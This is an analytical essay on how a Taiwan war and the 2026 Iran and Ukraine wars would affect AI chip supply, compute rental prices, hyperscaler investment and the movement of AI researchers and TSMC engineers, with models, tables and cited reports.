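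Governments would also decide who got the remaining chips. Leonard describes an exercise in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half and European officials felt confident that their economies would survive. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the chips, because Taiwan depends entirely on it for military support. If the United States normally buys less than half of Taiwan's exports, its supply would not fall in such a crisis, while Europe would get no Taiwanese chips. A model that divides the shortage evenly would therefore overstate the American loss and understate the European one.

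The same choice arises within a country. Suppose AI normally takes 25 of every 100 units of cutting-edge chip production, and 38 units survive. If every user took the same cut, AI would get 9.5 units. If AI came first, it would get all 25 and phone makers would get the rest. In practice, AI would gain much less than that from priority access to factories, since companies would still struggle to package the processors. Leonard also mentions shortages of pacemakers and insulin pumps, which a government would find hard to ignore. But most medical devices can use older chips, so they would take little factory space from AI.

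### The rental price of a chip

If new chips stop arriving, the chips already in data centres become more valuable. The same thing happened with cars in 2021, when buyers who could not get new cars bid up the price of used ones.

A simple model gives a sense of the size. Let d be wartime demand for compute as a share of what it would have been in peacetime, and e the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. With 90% of new chips cut off, the stock would grow to 1.15 times its starting size in a year instead of 2.5 times. The wartime rental price divided by the peacetime price would then be

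(d × 2.5/1.15)^(1/e).

| Fall in demand for compute | Customers cut back little (e = 0.5) | Moderately (e = 1) | A lot (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6%, the same as GDP | 4.1 times the peacetime price | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If demand for compute fell only as much as GDP, rents would end the year at 1.4 to 4.1 times their peacetime level. Demand would have to fall by more than 54% for rents to drop below that level. The peacetime level is what rents would be a year later without the war, which would probably be lower than today's because new chips make old ones less attractive. Where the table shows a doubling, customers might therefore see only that rents had stopped falling.

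The price of new chips would rise too. A major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%, according to a 2023 US International Trade Commission working paper cited by ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. That is an average for all logic chips, and prices for AI chips would probably rise more because so much of their supply depends on Taiwan and their buyers have so much money.

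Higher rents would help companies that own chips and hurt those that rent them. An AI developer that rents most of its compute might pay twice as much for the same work, while a hyperscaler could charge more for the chips it already has. Long contracts would reduce both effects at first, since a customer with two years left at a fixed price would pay no more until the contract ends. Governments might also cap rents or take over some of the capacity.

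Chip designers would have the worst year. Those that rely on Taiwan's fabs "would immediately see a suspension of cash flows", the political scientist Victor Shih says in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Shih also expects AI companies to be less able to serve their customers. That would be true of companies trying to grow, but it applies less to existing customers, whom companies could still serve with the chips they have installed.

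### From a recession to an AI budget

A small fall in GDP can cause a large fall in investment, because many of a company's costs stay the same when its sales drop. A hypothetical hyperscaler has revenue of $200 billion, including $50 billion from renting out compute, and costs of $130 billion. It invests the remaining $70 billion plus $30 billion that it borrows. If its non-compute sales fall by 6.6%, in line with GDP, and its costs don't change, it has about $60 billion left. If lenders also refuse to lend, it can invest at most $60 billion, 40% less than before.

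If the rents it charges double, its revenue rises to $240 billion and it can invest $110 billion without borrowing. If only a quarter of its customers' contracts come up for renewal that year, it can invest about $73 billion. In either case, a company with plenty of installed chips may have trouble finding things to buy long before it runs short of money.

The next table applies this to the roughly $600 billion that the five main hyperscalers were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The table splits this into $360 billion for chips and servers and $240 billion for buildings, power and cooling. That split is invented, as are all the wartime changes except the 59% price rise.

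| What happens | Chips delivered, compared with normal | Price per chip, compared with normal | Spending on chips | Other spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment falls in line with GDP | 93% | Same | $336 billion | $224 billion | $560 billion |
| Taiwan's chips stop and companies halve construction | 10% | 1.59 times | $57 billion | $120 billion | $177 billion |
| Taiwan's chips stop and the government keeps money flowing | 10% | 5 times | $180 billion | $390 billion | $570 billion |
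| Chips keep arriving but financing dries up | 50% | 0.8 times | $144 billion | $120 billion | $264 billion |

In the second case, AI investment falls by 70%. In the third, it falls by only 5%, because companies bid up the price of the few remaining chips and the government pays for new packaging plants and power stations. In both cases the country gets a tenth of its normal supply of new compute, so spending would be a poor measure of the wartime race.

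The lost investment would also reduce American GDP by less than its full amount, because GDP counts what a country produces and so excludes imports. In the second case, investment falls by $423 billion, about 1.4% of US GDP. But if the missing servers would all have been imported, only the $120 billion fall in other spending would directly reduce GDP, by about 0.4%. The profits of American chip designers would fall too, but the country could still lose most of a year's new compute with little effect on that year's GDP.

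**Paying to avoid the shortage**

Before a war, companies could protect themselves against losing Taiwan's chips by buying American-made ones, which cost over 25% more. Mickle reports that most were reluctant to do this. At a 25% premium, a company that spends $10 billion a year on chips would pay another $2.5 billion to buy American. If losing its supply would cost it $25 billion, the premium is worthwhile only when the chance of losing Taiwan's chips is above 10% a year.

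But competition makes the protection look less valuable to a company than it is to the country. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey describes executives as thinking, "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed", and a company may keep its market share if its rivals lose their chips too. A hyperscaler whose installed chips would double in rental value has even less reason to pay for protection. And until America has its own packaging plants, making chips in Arizona does little to protect a company's AI supply.

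### What falling share prices do

Share prices could affect the race before any chip shipments stopped. According to *Scared Strait*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, markets would react at once if investors thought war was imminent, and damage to the rest of the economy would come later. CSIS thinks financial distress would substantially harm the real economy only if the crisis was prolonged. A two-week scare would probably not affect most data centre projects, but a year of rising tension might lead lenders to charge more interest or stop lending to weaker companies.

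AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 without a war. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

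Such a fall directly affects companies that sell shares to pay for chips. If a company's share price drops by a quarter, it has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Hyperscalers depend less on selling shares because their other businesses bring in a lot of cash. Developers and smaller cloud firms that spend more than they earn are in the most danger, and some of them train frontier models.

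The autumn fall in AI shares is good evidence that investors can lose confidence in AI quickly, but it is a poor guide to what a Taiwan war would do to chip prices. Investors worried that companies were buying too much compute to earn a good return on it, whereas a war would make compute scarce. Shares in a company with data centres already full of chips might then recover while shares in chip designers kept falling.

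Fear of war could even increase spending for a while. A company that expected chip supplies from Taiwan to stop would want to buy as many chips as it could beforehand, and so would its rivals. With the factories already full, most of the extra money would go into higher prices. Tension would probably speed up orders from hyperscalers with the cash to stockpile, but frighten off the lenders that many start-ups need to finance their purchases.

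### What the models leave out

Bloomberg Economics expects China to ban exports of critical minerals and magnets immediately in a war, but its estimate does not count their loss. The ban would make the American loss larger than 6.6%. It would also reduce the supply of compute by slowing the surviving chip factories in other countries and making replacements harder to build.

The model's financial shock also looks small. It is about the size of the one after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Taiwan, unlike Russia, makes the main product of the world's most valuable companies. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026, and the largest technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500. Bloomberg Economics says a market crash and a slump in AI investment could add to the American loss.

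Falling share prices might still add only moderately to GDP losses. If those ten companies lost 30% of their value, or $4.2 trillion, and shareholders spent three cents less for every dollar they lost, spending would fall by $126 billion, or about 0.4% of US GDP. The effect on AI could be far larger, because many developers need investors to keep paying for compute that does not yet earn a profit.

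Some omissions make the estimates too high. China would probably spend more on its military, which Bloomberg Economics says could cushion its loss, and American military spending would do the same for the United States. Stockpiles and substitute chips would also reduce losses.

Both main war estimates exclude the use of nuclear weapons. Gompert and colleagues assume that neither side would use them, because neither would think its losses serious enough to risk nuclear retaliation. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland, so every American and Chinese data centre survives in its estimate. If attacks destroyed some of them, rents for the rest would rise further, but so would the cost of protecting and insuring them.

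The headline figures also cover only the first year. If American output then returned to normal in equal yearly steps, the losses over four years would be 6.6%, 5%, 3.3% and 1.7% of GDP. Together they come to about $5 trillion, two and a half times the first year's loss.

Most of the harm to AI would come after the first year, because a chip not installed in 2027 would have done most of its work in 2028 and later. A one-year war that set compute back ten months might delay AI's benefits by ten months too. By the estimate of those benefits that Abraham and colleagues cite, the delay would cost the world $14 trillion to $21 trillion, more than the $10.6 trillion Bloomberg Economics estimates for the whole first year of war. The benefits may never be that large, and better algorithms could shorten the delay, but even a third of that loss would be too large to leave out of an estimate of the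 war's cost.

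## What war does to the supply of AI researchers and chip engineers

Estimates of the cost of a Taiwan war include lost chips, trade and investment, but they leave out the AI researchers and chip engineers the war could scatter.

Unlike installed chips, researchers can resign and move abroad, and governments can draft them, refuse them visas, stop them from leaving or bar them from secret work. Some of what researchers and engineers know is tacit knowledge, which exists only in their heads, and a company loses it when they leave. A TSMC engineer, for example, may have learned over years to rescue a failing process with a small adjustment that no manual mentions.

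War could greatly change each country's share of AI researchers and chip engineers while hardly changing the total. Unlike a chip destroyed by a missile, a researcher who moves from California to Beijing can still work, so the United States loses one researcher and China gains one.

### Where AI researchers come from

American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. Most of the evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, because companies rarely publish staff lists. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

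Most top Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed, despite hostility short of war between the two countries. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 still were, 10 had gone to China and three were in other countries. Those six years included long visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

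The ten who went to China had disproportionate influence. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Newer researchers are less likely to come to the United States in the first place.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Worked at American institutions | 59% | 42% |

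Half of the presenters at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, according to a count by The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China. China could therefore keep a strong AI workforce even if a war cut it off from American universities.

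Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, says the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. About half of the decline since 2017 therefore came in a single year. The chapter's chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the fall may come from people leaving. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country.

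### Both governments are restricting movement

In 2026, China began requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. The authorities also barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while they investigated the company's $2 billion sale to Meta.

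China now requires the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people the government thinks endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

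These rules keep experts in China, but they may also lead some promising students to leave. An ambitious student who expects to lose the right to travel after becoming important has a reason to go abroad early and stay there.

American restrictions mostly limit who can enter the country. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long visa delays and proposals to ban them. In September 2025 Donald Trump put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

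The two countries have begun to separate their workforces without a war. A war would speed this up, but the later it started, the fewer people it would cause to move, because more would have moved already.

### What earlier wars did to science

Nazi Germany provides unusually good evidence on what happens when a country loses scientists. In April 1933 the government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors. Years later, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare the value of people and facilities. Departments that lost little are a fair comparison for those that lost a lot, because neither the dismissals nor the bombs had much to do with how productive a department would otherwise have been.

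Losing 10% of its scientists caused a lasting drop of 0.2 standard deviations in a department's output, while losing 10% of its facilities caused a temporary drop of only 0.05. Waldinger found in related work that the decline lasted because good scientists had attracted other good scientists, and departments that lost them hired less able replacements for decades.

Chips probably matter more than a quarter as much as people, the ratio Waldinger found for equipment. According to a summary of the research published by the LSE, modern science relies much more on expensive equipment than the science he studied. Frontier AI is an extreme case. The size of each loss matters too. If 90% of new chips were cut off for a year, the world would have 54% less compute than in peacetime. Even if compute mattered only a quarter as much as people, that would do as much damage as losing 13.5% of researchers.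 This extrapolates far beyond the losses Waldinger studied, but it shows that a chip shortage could easily do more harm than a moderate loss of talent.

**What the receiving country gains**

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied how chemists who left after the Nazi dismissals affected American invention. Germany and Austria had 535 academic chemists. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. The study divides chemical invention into 166 fields. In 60 of them, at least one émigré held an American patent. In the other 106, other German or Austrian chemists held American patents but no émigré did.

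After 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, so a second estimate uses what dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933. It puts the effect at 71%. Adjusting for each field's earlier trend lowers the estimate the most, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The 26 émigrés had such a large effect because they drew in new people, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Americans already working in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' collaborators became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s, so a country that gained AI researchers during a two-year war might see most of the benefit after the war ended.

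The gain also depends on whether the newcomers have enough resources to work with. Moser and colleagues cite a study which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields moved to the United States, probably because both groups were competing for a fixed number of journal pages and other resources. In a Taiwan war, the fixed resource would be chips. If an AI laboratory hired 500 refugees, they might mostly take computing time from its existing staff.

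**What happens when the exchange of ideas stops**

War can affect scientists' work even if they never move. When the First World War began, journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, the Allies boycotted German scientists. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects using lists of the world's university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

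The share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to older enemy research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new work, rather than that they refused to cite it.

The researchers then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on research from home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had depended on work from the enemy camp, fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists, who had not. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the other half.

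American and Chinese AI researchers would both have something to lose if war cut them off from each other. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers have written more papers together since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries.

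But a break as complete as the one in 1914 is unlikely. A paper posted online reaches Beijing in seconds, and blocking it would be much harder than stopping a ship full of journals. A war would probably harm university research more than the frontier laboratories, because the leading American companies have already stopped publishing much of how they train their best models.

### Russia and Israel

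Technology workers can leave quickly once a war begins. In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country, roughly a tenth of the workforce at IT companies. He also said that 80% of them were still working for Russian companies. Workers who emigrate can therefore remain part of their home country's industry, at least when their work needs only a laptop.

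Independent data support the official figure. Johannes Wachs tracked the locations that software developers listed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1% of Russian developers had listed a new country, compared with 2.8% in similar countries not directly involved in the war. Those who left had been more active and worked with more people than those who stayed, so the number who left probably understates the loss. When Russia began drafting reservists in September 2022, it exempted some IT workers, and a government that valued its AI researchers would probably do the same.

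Israel had a smaller exodus and a much larger call-up. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, counted 8,300 technology workers, 2.1% of the total, who left the country for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. By industry estimates, the army called up 10% to 15% of technology workers at the start of the war. If an army takes 12% of a company's staff for three months, the company loses 3% of its work for that year. If 2.1% of the staff leave for good, the company loses about 2% of its work every year until it replaces them.

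A war between the United States and China would differ from the Russian and Israeli cases. American AI laboratories rely heavily on staff from China, while Russian and Israeli technology companies did not rely heavily on staff from the enemy country. American researchers would also be far from the fighting and have less reason to flee, but Taiwan's engineers would be in the war zone.

### What would happen to TSMC's engineers?

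Skilled people are already scarce in Taiwan. In June 2026 TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, named a shortage of specialists as one of the main limits on the chip industry, according to Ferra.ru's *Глава TSMC предупредил о нехватке кадров и воды на Тайване* (2026). Taiwan keeps former conscripts in its reserves, so a general mobilisation could take engineers away from the fabs before any fighting reached the plants. In a blockade, the government would probably exempt most of these engineers because it would need the income from chips.

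Several Americans have proposed evacuating Taiwan's most important chip engineers. Richards (2025) sets out a detailed version in *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists*. American officials would quietly identify the engineers and managers essential to leading-edge production and agree on a voluntary evacuation plan with Taiwan. The United States, Japan, South Korea and European allies would prepare housing, schools, laboratories and jobs. TSMC's site in Arizona is one possible destination.

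Richards's model is Operation Paperclip, in which the United States brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to America after the Second World War. The comparison is weak on timing, because Germany had already surrendered and American troops controlled the places where many of the scientists lived. The evacuation from Taiwan would have to happen before or during an attack, past Chinese ships and aircraft. A closer parallel for China is the Soviet operation, also described by Richards, that forcibly moved thousands of German rocket specialists to the Soviet Union.

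Evacuating only TSMC's specialists would be far easier than evacuating its whole staff, which numbered about 73,000 when Yadav and Reason wrote their report. If each employee brought two relatives, moving everyone would take about 730 flights with 300 passengers each, while moving 2,000 specialists and their families would take 20. But 2,000 people might not be enough to run a fab, because teams hold so much of the knowledge collectively. Engineers from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, might also be able to fill some of the gaps the specialists left.

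Evacuating Taiwan's chip engineers early would cut the island's chip income just when it needed money for its defence, and people might take it as a sign that the island was lost. If officials waited, China could close the airports. Yadav and Reason also doubt that all the engineers would return after a Taiwanese victory, since many would have settled into good jobs elsewhere.

In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, publicly denied it, and the defence minister said the military's war games included no such evacuation, according to Taiwan News.

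Denying China working fabs is a weak reason to evacuate the engineers, because China would struggle to run captured fabs even if it held the engineers. As CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points out, Washington could cut off the American and allied equipment and support that the fabs need.

The better reason for an evacuation is to rebuild production elsewhere, which changes who should be on the list. Richards gives priority to experts in advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. But if war came before TSMC had packaging plants in Arizona, the worst American shortage would be in packaging. A few hundred packaging engineers might then increase the supply of AI chips more than the same number of lithography experts would, though they would still need machines and a building.

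### Would American laboratories lose or gain people?

American AI laboratories would probably lose staff in a war with China, because many of their employees were born there. Chinese exit controls would also stop most replacements from coming.

Some of the losses would come from American security rules. Many people in Silicon Valley already worry that Chinese nationals will pass secrets to Beijing, and The Star says these fears are "not unfounded". In a war, the government might require a security clearance for frontier AI work, which would exclude most foreign citizens. The conference data don't show how many people this would affect, because they record where researchers studied, not their citizenship. Many who studied in China years ago are now American citizens.

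Others might leave because they fear for their parents in China or refuse to work on weapons aimed at the country where they grew up. They might go to Canada, Britain or Singapore instead of China, which would hurt the United States without helping its enemy.

The United States has historical reasons both to exclude foreign-born scientists and to keep them. Refugees from Germany and its allies, including Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, played central roles in the Manhattan Project. But in 1940 the United States tightened its visa policy for fear of "enemy agents", as Moser and colleagues note, although many of those it kept out were fleeing the Nazis. In 1950 it stripped the Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his security clearance. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. Excluding a suspected spy can do more damage than any spying would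 have done, if the suspect is talented enough and goes to work for the other side.

The United States could gain people from Taiwan, but most would be chip engineers. They could help build fabs but could not easily replace researchers who train models. The United States might also attract AI researchers from other Asian countries that felt threatened. To benefit, it would have to reverse the recent fall in arrivals while tightening security, which would be politically difficult.

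### Putting a number on lost people

No published estimate of a Taiwan war's cost includes the loss of talent. The closest figure is in TechSpot's *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*, which says that evacuating TSMC's staff could cost the world economy more than $1 trillion. That figure covers economic disruption, not what the engineers' knowledge would be worth in another country.

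One reason for the gap is that economic models track goods that industries sell to each other, and an unpublished idea in an AI laboratory has no price. Most estimates also cover only the first year, while much of the damage from losing a researcher comes later. Nobody knows how many people would leave, either.

A rough estimate is still possible. Let s be the share of the workforce that leaves, r their output compared with that of an average colleague, and T the number of years needed to replace them all. If replacements arrive steadily, the loss, in months of the whole workforce's output, is

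12 × s × r × T/2.

In the table, the 38% comes from the 2022 conference data and the 10% from Russia. The other numbers are invented.

| What happens | Share lost | Output compared with average | Years to replace | Months of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-style departure from AI laboratories | 10% | Same | 2 | 1.2 |
| American laboratories lose half of their Chinese-trained researchers | 19% | Same | 4 | 4.6 |
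| The same, but those who leave are twice as productive | 19% | Twice | 4 | 9.1 |
| American laboratories lose all of their Chinese-trained researchers | 38% | Same | 4 | 9.1 |
| Taiwan loses half of its leading-edge chip engineers | 50% | Same | 6 | 18 |

A year without Taiwan's chips would cause a ten-month delay. Losing half of the Chinese-trained researchers would do less damage, unless the best of them were among those who left.

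The two delays should not be added together, because when chips are short, some researchers are waiting for computing time, and losing a few of them slows research less. Suppose that research output depends equally on people and compute, growing with the square root of each. Losing 19% of the researchers would then reduce output by 10%. But the very best researchers might become more valuable in a shortage, because good ideas are the main way to get more out of a fixed number of chips.

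The formula also leaves out the researchers a rival gains. Suppose the two countries start with equal numbers of researchers and the United States loses 19% of its own. China would then have 35% more researchers than the United States if half of those lost go to China, and 23% more if none do.

### Could AI replace the people?

AI that can do research would make these losses much smaller. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. A laboratory with such a system could replace a lost researcher in minutes instead of years, so T in the formula would fall almost to zero.

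The United States might have enough chips to replace lost researchers with AI. Suppose an American workforce of 10,000 loses 1,900 researchers, and an AI doing one person's work takes 100 H100-equivalents. Replacing them all would take 190,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the 29 million the country probably has at the end of 2026. These inputs are guesses, but even ten times as many chips per researcher would use only about 7% of the stock. Finding enough compute for experiments would be harder. Thousands of AIs doing research would soon produce more ideas than a laboratory had the compute to test, and a war over Taiwan would keep that compute from growing. A country that relied on AI for its research would depend less on foreign talent and more on chips.

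People could remain a bottleneck until AI can do the whole job. If AI did 90% of the work on every project but each still needed an experienced person to choose its direction, losing 19% of those people could stop nearly a fifth of the projects. The remaining staff could take on more projects, though probably with worse judgement about what to try.

AI would be slower to replace chip engineers than AI researchers. A model can learn from published papers and code, but much of what TSMC's engineers know isn't in either. It could learn some of this from sensor readings and maintenance records, but TSMC keeps those secret. People would also still have to install and repair the machines. So the knowledge that China would find hardest to capture would also be the hardest for the United States to rebuild with AI.

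AI systems that do research cannot be drafted or emigrate, but spies can steal copies of them, and a rival could run as many copies as its chips allow. As AI takes over more of the research, a laboratory would lose less by excluding staff it did not fully trust and have more to fear from keeping them. That could lead American laboratories to exclude Chinese-born researchers sooner, perhaps before the AI was good enough to replace them.

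## What the 2026 Iran war and the war in Ukraine did to computing capacity

Two recent wars have damaged working data centres and disrupted supplies that AI depends on. In 2026 Iran bombed American-owned data centres in the Gulf, and fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Asia gets much of its gas and helium. Russia has been at war in Ukraine for almost five years, under sanctions that stop it from buying advanced chips legally. In October, Ukrainian drones began hitting Russian data centres.

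### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The Iran war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and knocking out banking apps. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck its site, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). The business news service EnterpriseAM reports that a nearby strike damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and that a second Bahraini site was damaged in April.

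The 2026 strikes in the Gulf were probably the first time a country had deliberately bombed commercial data centres. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) called them a new precedent. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian missile had hit a data centre in Ukraine, but it belonged to the government.

Iran's intention is harder to prove, though it is unlikely to have hit two Amazon sites in one night by accident. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology giants and the Emirati AI company G42. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) counts 29 targets, perhaps because it includes sites as well as companies. It argues that Iran chose Amazon because the American military was using Claude, which runs on Amazon's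 cloud, to help find targets in Iran. That would give Iran a motive, but it does not show that the military used Amazon's data centers in the Gulf for this work.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre being built for OpenAI and others near an air base that hosts American troops. The video showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

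The two sides agreed on a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in June. India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz, asks ships to register* (2026) reported on 19 June that the strait had reopened. But by 12 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). Talks in September also failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

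Strikes have continued since then, but less intensely than in March. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that helped Iran's enemies. According to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, and an American blockade had by then turned back or redirected at least 163 ships.

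### How cautious the Gulf became

Amazon's losses have lasted far longer than the first wave of fighting. In September the company still could not restore service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and it had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time.

Insurance costs have risen sharply. Tahir Gok, a consultant who advises on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers were more reluctant to commit money to new projects.

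The UAE is also rethinking its planned 5-gigawatt campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. Officials had planned a single site of 26 square kilometres. Six people told Reuters that officials now want to spread most of the campus across the country, put some buildings underground and add air defences. The most sensitive facilities might go inside mountains.

Putting data centres underground is expensive but probably affordable. In Russia it adds 40% to construction costs, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* (2026). If buildings, power and cooling made up 40% of Stargate UAE's $30 billion cost, a 40% increase in that portion would add $4.8 billion, or 16% of the total. A government that wants AI for strategic reasons might pay that, but the extra cost might lead a company to build in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi.

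So far, companies' caution has mostly affected how and where they build. Construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf. G42's data centre division expects Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts to be ready by the end of 2026. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, although only $2 billion of this was new.

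OpenAI has not pulled back either. On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one under which the state oil company will use OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE. ExxonMobil and Chevron had just cancelled their executives' trips to the same conference over safety fears, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). But the announcement included no contract values. OpenAI also had good reason to look committed, because it was trying to raise money from Emirati funds.

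Some investment may be going to regions outside the Gulf. A private equity manager told Semafor in March that interest in European data centres was higher than expected. In Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*, a Morgan Stanley analyst predicts that hyperscalers could move projects to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia, while a consultant at Control Risks sees no slowdown in the Gulf. Moving a project from Abu Dhabi to Tokyo would reduce the Gulf's share of the world's compute but, apart from any delay, would not change the total.

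The Gulf also had little of the world's AI compute. Iran hit only a handful of the region's 233 data centres, and the Amazon and Oracle sites it attacked were not AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would equal 0.4% of the 50.4-gigawatt capacity of all American data centres, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would equal about a tenth.

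### Hyperscalers spent more

The largest American cloud companies raised their investment plans after the war began. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares what four of them expected to spend in 2026. The figures cover all capital spending, most of which now goes to AI.

| Company | Expected in January | Expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
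| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion between July and October, but it blamed late deliveries of data centre capacity from other companies.

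This is strong evidence that the Iran war did not stop the compute build-up. It does not show that the war sped up the build-up, because these companies were already expanding fast for their customers, and higher chip prices would also raise spending.

But the companies now depend more on outside money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its own spending. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. A war that frightened lenders could therefore do more damage now than in February.

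### Gas, helium and Gulf money

In April, Epoch AI examined how AI would be affected if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. It concluded that the effect would be small unless the war became much larger. Its reasoning is useful for other wars too, because it distinguishes supplies that chipmakers can get by outbidding other buyers from supplies they cannot replace.

**Electricity for chip factories**

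The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, so their chip factories looked vulnerable.

But electricity is a small part of what a chip costs. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. At roughly 11 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of the company's revenue. The table assumes that power normally costs 3% of revenue, TSMC keeps 50% of revenue as operating profit, and it does not raise its prices.

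| Price of electricity | Power cost as a share of revenue | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3% | 50% |
| 1.7 times normal | 5% | 48% |
| 4 times | 12% | 41% |
| 10 times | 30% | 23% |
| 18 times | 54% | A loss of 1% |

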